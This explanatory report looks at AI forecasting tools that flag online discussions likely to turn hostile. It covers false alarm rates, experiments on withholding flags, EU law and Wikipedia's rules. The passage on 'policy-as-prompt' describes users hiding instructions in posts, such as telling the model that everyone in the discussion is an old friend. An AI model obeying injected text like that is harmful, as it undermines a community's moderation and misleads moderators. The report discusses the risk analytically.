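Withheld flags would also let moderators find out whether they had judged a discussion correctly, and they could learn from this. The volunteers in Kim and colleagues' experiment got this feedback after every discussion, and they raised fewer false alarms in their second round.

The ethical objection to withholding flags is that people could get hurt. If stepping in lowers the share of flagged discussions that end in an attack from 12% to 8%, withholding 200 flags allows about eight attacks that a moderator would have prevented, on people who never agreed to be part of a test. This objection matters most where moderators can respond to every flag, and often they can't. A volunteer with five hours a week would leave about 130 of the 363 flags unread anyway. Choosing those at random does little extra harm, except that a volunteer who would have started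 with the highest scores may miss some of the most urgent discussions.

A community could also run the tool silently for a few weeks before launch, while moderators work as usual. Nobody would lose any existing protection, but the trial would measure precision only for those weeks. After launch, moderators could exempt the highest scores or any discussion involving threats, though the estimate would then cover only the rest.

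### Better forecasts or milder responses instead

Some of the effort that goes into explanations might do more good if it went into reducing false alarms. If the false alarm rate fell by half, from 34.2% to 17.1%, with the same recall, a community where 5% of discussions derail would get 162 false alarms per 1,000 discussions instead of 325. That would save moderators about three and a half hours of reading, while explanatory tags like those in the Snapchat experiment would save about 35 minutes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations shown after the AI's prediction raised people's confidence without changing their accuracy.

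But moderators would still need to catch errors with a better model. Even with half as many false alarms, only 19% of flags in that community would be correct. Halving them could take a while, since the false alarm rate fell by about two-fifths between CRAFT in 2019 and Gemma in the 2025 benchmark. Newer models may improve faster.

Limiting moderators to mild responses reduces the harm of their mistakes, though not their number. A platform could allow only a neutral reminder in response to a forecast and reserve removals and bans for comments that have broken a rule. The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues suggests that this limit has to be separate from the explanation, since people who had better help choosing the right provision were no more lenient.

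Mild responses may also make moderators less careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check a suggestion only when the likely loss from a mistake outweighs the effort of checking. If so, a moderator who can at most post a reminder has less reason to read the discussion first. Reminders can still do harm, because Wikipedia editors tend to assume that an administrator who turns up is preparing to punish someone.

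For a team that can make only one or two improvements, accuracy and mild responses seem a better choice than explanations, because they help even when moderators are tired or in a hurry. It is still worth adding the explanation that is easiest to build, a quotation of the comment behind the flag with a link to its place in the discussion. Without it, a moderator may post a reminder under Ben's joke, and others in the thread will assume that Ben did something wrong.

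## What do laws and community rules require moderators to be told?

European law requires platforms to publish how accurate their moderation software is and to tell users why they removed a post. It entitles a moderator looking at a flag on a civil discussion to very little information. The EU's AI Act has rules that would help that moderator, including one about overreliance, but they apply only to high-risk systems, which a forecasting model on a public forum almost certainly isn't. Wikipedia's rules do more to protect the people in the discussion, because they limit what an administrator may do with a forecast.

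Moderators need to be able to judge a single flag, users need to know why someone stepped in and how to object, and the public and regulators need to know how the tool performs overall. The table shows whom each rule serves and whether it still applies when a flag leads only to a reminder or closer monitoring.

| Rule | Whom it serves | Does it apply to a reminder or closer watching? |
|---|---|---|
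| Digital Services Act, Article 15: published error rates | Public and regulators | Probably, except for small firms |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17: statement of reasons | User | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20: complaints | User | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 12: contact point | User | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26: instructions and human oversight | Moderator | No, because the tool isn't high-risk |
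| AI Act, Article 4: AI literacy | Moderator | Yes, but with no minimum standard |
| Wikipedia: no sanction without an offence | User | Yes |

### Is a forecast moderation at all?

The Digital Services Act is the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, from web hosts to social networks. In the text released by the Council of the EU, Article 3 defines content moderation as activities, automated or not, by which providers aim in particular to detect, identify and address illegal content or information that breaks their terms and conditions. This includes measures such as removing or demoting a post and suspending an account.

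A flag on a civil discussion fits this awkwardly because no comment is illegal or against the rules yet, so there is nothing to detect. But the platform runs the tool to deal with rule-breaking comments sooner, and the words "in particular" leave room for other aims. The broader reading, which covers these flags, seems more natural, and a cautious platform would adopt it.

The definition covers only what providers do. Most of Reddit's moderators and all of Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers, so the Act may not cover a reminder from one of them, even where it would cover the same reminder from a paid employee. A tool that the site itself supplies is harder to exclude. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users post, so no platform has to run such a tool.

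### Published error rates

Article 15 requires providers to report publicly on their moderation at least once a year. According to *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the text from the compliance firm Prighter, the report must include the precise purposes of any automated tools, indicators of their accuracy, their possible rate of error and any safeguards. Firms with fewer than 50 staff are generally exempt, unless they run a very large platform. The duty would cover a tool whose flags lead only to reminders, because it applies to the software regardless of the response to its output.

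The article doesn't specify which error rate to publish, and the choice matters a great deal for forecasts. In the earlier example of 1,000 discussions, 50 of which derail, the tool raises 325 false alarms and misses 12 derailments. The platform could truthfully report that the tool misclassifies 34% of discussions, that it misses 24% of derailments, or that 90% of its flags are wrong. A tool that never flagged anything would misclassify only 5% of discussions. Moderators reviewing a queue of flags need to know that 90% of them are wrong.

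The first of these reports to use the European Commission's common machine-readable templates came out in February 2026. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. That could reveal that a tool works badly in Polish, but not that it works badly on a dialect of English. The figures also cover a whole platform, so they can't show a moderator how often flags are wrong in one forum.

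Article 15 also requires providers to report what training and assistance they give their moderators. It doesn't set a minimum, so a platform could comply by reporting that it gives very little.

### Reasons and complaints

Article 17 requires a platform to send the user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. In the wording reproduced by Prighter, the statement covers the facts behind the decision and any use of automated means, including whether they detected the content. An unofficial copy of *Article 17* also lists the legal or contractual ground, an explanation of why the content breaches it, and the user's options for redress.

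Article 17 doesn't apply to a polite reminder, or to a moderator who just keeps reading, because neither restricts anything. If the platform pushed a discussion down the page because of a high score, it would have to explain which rule the existing comments break. It couldn't do that for a civil discussion, because it would be acting on a comment that nobody has written. Unless its terms forbid heated discussion as such, a platform would struggle to justify any restriction based on a forecast alone.

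The text doesn't settle whether the statement must mention the tool when a moderator starts watching a discussion because of a flag and removes an insult ten minutes later. The moderator found the insult, but only because the flag led them to the discussion. Mentioning the tool would take one line.

Article 20 lets users complain about such restrictions for at least six months. The platform must have qualified staff supervise the decision on the complaint and can't leave it to automated means alone. This doesn't guarantee an independent decision, because a reviewer who sees the original score before reading the discussion may be swayed by it, as the radiologists in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues were.

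Someone who objects to a reminder has no restriction to complain about, but they can still write to the platform. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires every provider to offer users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools (Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the Act). The Act leaves EU data protection law in force. A score stored next to a username is probably personal data, so the user may be entitled to a copy, even if the score never led to any action.

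### Is a forecasting tool high-risk?

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its detailed duties on high-risk systems. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which doesn't include content moderation. The National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the entries, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds biometrics, migration and access to essential services. The remaining entry covers justice and democratic processes.

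Emotion recognition is on the list, but the Act defines it by its use of biometric data, such as faces or voices, so a model that scores written comments for tension falls outside that definition.

The classification depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself. An employer who ran the same forecasting model on staff chat to evaluate employees' behaviour could well be using a high-risk system, because the employment entry covers monitoring workers' behaviour. A platform might be too if its software rated its paid moderators by how often they accept flags.

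The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The amendment didn't change Articles 13, 14 and 26, which come close to what a moderator would want:

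- Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the maker measured it, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also help users interpret the output.
- Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits and can disregard or override its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, especially when the system makes recommendations.
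- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Most of these requirements are for transparency about the tool as a whole, so a maker could meet much of them without explaining any single flag. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, because general warnings about AI errors have only a small effect. Being able to override a flag is more useful, provided the moderator has time to read the discussion.

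### What the AI Act requires now

Article 4 is the only rule in the AI Act that already helps moderators who use a forecasting tool. Companies that make or use any AI system must take steps to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate it on their behalf. They have to consider what those people already know and whom the system will affect. Until July 2026, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Under the amended article, they don't have to guarantee any particular level, so a help page on false alarms might be enough.

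Volunteer moderators may count as operating a tool on the platform's behalf if the platform supplies it. This rule probably doesn't help a volunteer who installs a browser plug-in, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market wherever they are based, so an American firm selling a forecasting tool to European forums would have to follow it.

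If software writes and posts the reminder itself, Article 50 probably requires the maker to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI system. That duty has applied since August 2026.

The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. Testing whether a tool raises more false alarms for one ethnic group requires data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. A new Article 4a lets makers and users of systems that aren't high-risk process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article doesn't require anyone to run the test, so moderators can ask for false alarm rates by group but can't insist on them.

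Regulators have much stronger rights than moderators. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, now has sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on AI systems that are part of very large platforms. It can order a company to provide access to its systems and explain them, a power moderators don't have.

### What Wikipedia requires of itself

Schluger and colleagues report that Wikipedia administrators may impose formal sanctions, such as blocks and bans on interacting with another editor, only after a "tangible offense". Until then, an administrator can do only what any other editor could do, even if the forecast score is high. Far more accurate forecasts would not change this, because the rule depends on what someone has done.

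The rule doesn't remove every effect of a flag. Administrators have wide discretion over when to remove a personal attack, and one who has been watching a discussion because of its score may be quicker to treat a borderline comment as an offence. The rule also gives administrators no information about the tool.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes model cards for its machine learning models. Each card is a public wiki page that describes the model's purpose, the uses to avoid, its training data and its test results. Editors can question a card on its talk page. A model card for a forecasting tool could give moderators error rates and warn them against using scores to assign blame, but it couldn't explain a particular flag.

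On English Wikipedia, a group of experienced editors also normally has to approve a bot that edits pages, often after a trial run. This review is aimed at software that changes pages, not at websites that only read and rank talk pages, like the prototype the nine administrators tried. The researchers themselves put a password on the prototype to prevent misuse.

Wikipedia has used bots against vandalism since 2006, and many editors work through queues that software sorts by likelihood of vandalism. Schluger and colleagues argue that CRAFT is mature enough to be useful because its F1 score of 69.8% is close to those of some models in ORES, a scoring service that editors already used. The comparison overstates the usefulness of forecasts, because an editor can usually confirm vandalism by looking at the edit, so a wrong score wastes only a few seconds.

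### Giving the rules to a language model

A community could also write its rules into a prompt and ask a general-purpose language model to apply them. This approach, called "policy-as-prompt", appeals to platforms because they can change a rule by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy and returns a decision with an explanation.

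Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that putting a community's rules in a prompt can't govern what the model does. One technical reason is that models rank instructions from the company that built them above those from users, so a model may override a community's rules. People can also hide instructions in their posts. In a forecasting tool, a participant might add a line telling the model that everyone in the conversation is an old friend who enjoys arguing.

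Their other reasons concern the community. Moderators who stop applying the rules lose the practice that taught them what the rules mean. The community may reword its guidelines so the model interprets them correctly, and some moderators may keep the prompt secret because they fear people will get around it. Members would then be unable to read the rules in the form the model uses.

The paper is an argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens. Trained forecasting models such as CRAFT offer no guarantees either, and they are harder to inspect because moderators can't read their learned parameters the way they can read a prompt. But a prompt shows only what the model was told to do, and moderators would still need error rates from their community to know what the model does.

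Better models might fix the technical faults, but Neumann and colleagues also object that a language model can't take responsibility for a decision. They conclude that it should only assist people, and that users must be able to contest the outcome. A forecast that prompts a moderator to read a discussion meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if the people in the discussion can find out that the forecast played a part.

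### Who should see a forecast?

The main argument for secrecy is that people who know how the tool works can write around it. This is less worrying for forecasts than for spam, because the obvious way to lower a forecast score is to be more polite. People who stay civil while wearing others down are the greater concern, since they could learn to keep the score low. Instant feedback on a draft, which ConvoWizard gave its users, would help them most, and a published error rate or threshold would help them much less. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because CRAFT is publicly available and anyone with some technical skill can score their own drafts with it.

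Stigma is a better reason for keeping individual flags private. A public label reading "likely to turn hostile" would mark people who have broken no rule, and most of the labels would be wrong where few discussions derail. A participant who sees the label may also read the next comment as an attack. These risks don't justify hiding the tool's existence.

People may also hold back if they know that software is scoring them. But the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians, wants platforms to stop demoting posts without telling the author, because users can't defend their freedom of expression against a measure they don't know about. This argument has little force when a moderator only reads a public discussion, since that doesn't restrict anyone. It has more force when the moderator posts a reminder. Without an explanation, the people in the discussion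 will probably assume that one of them reported the others, which could start the quarrel the reminder was meant to prevent. The moderator could avoid this by adding a sentence saying that software suggested checking the discussion and that nobody has broken a rule.

Showing the forecast to participants has some appeal because they can calm down without an administrator stepping in. Schluger and colleagues suggested studying this, and ConvoWizard's users did see such forecasts. But someone trying to provoke another person could take a rising score as a sign that they are succeeding. A message that describes the tension without a number, and appears only to people writing a reply, would help a provoker less.

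Volunteer moderators also take part in their community's discussions. A moderator who is losing an argument could see its forecast score rising and step in as a moderator before the other person has done anything wrong. The simplest protection is to hide the scores of discussions the moderator has commented in and send those flags to a colleague.
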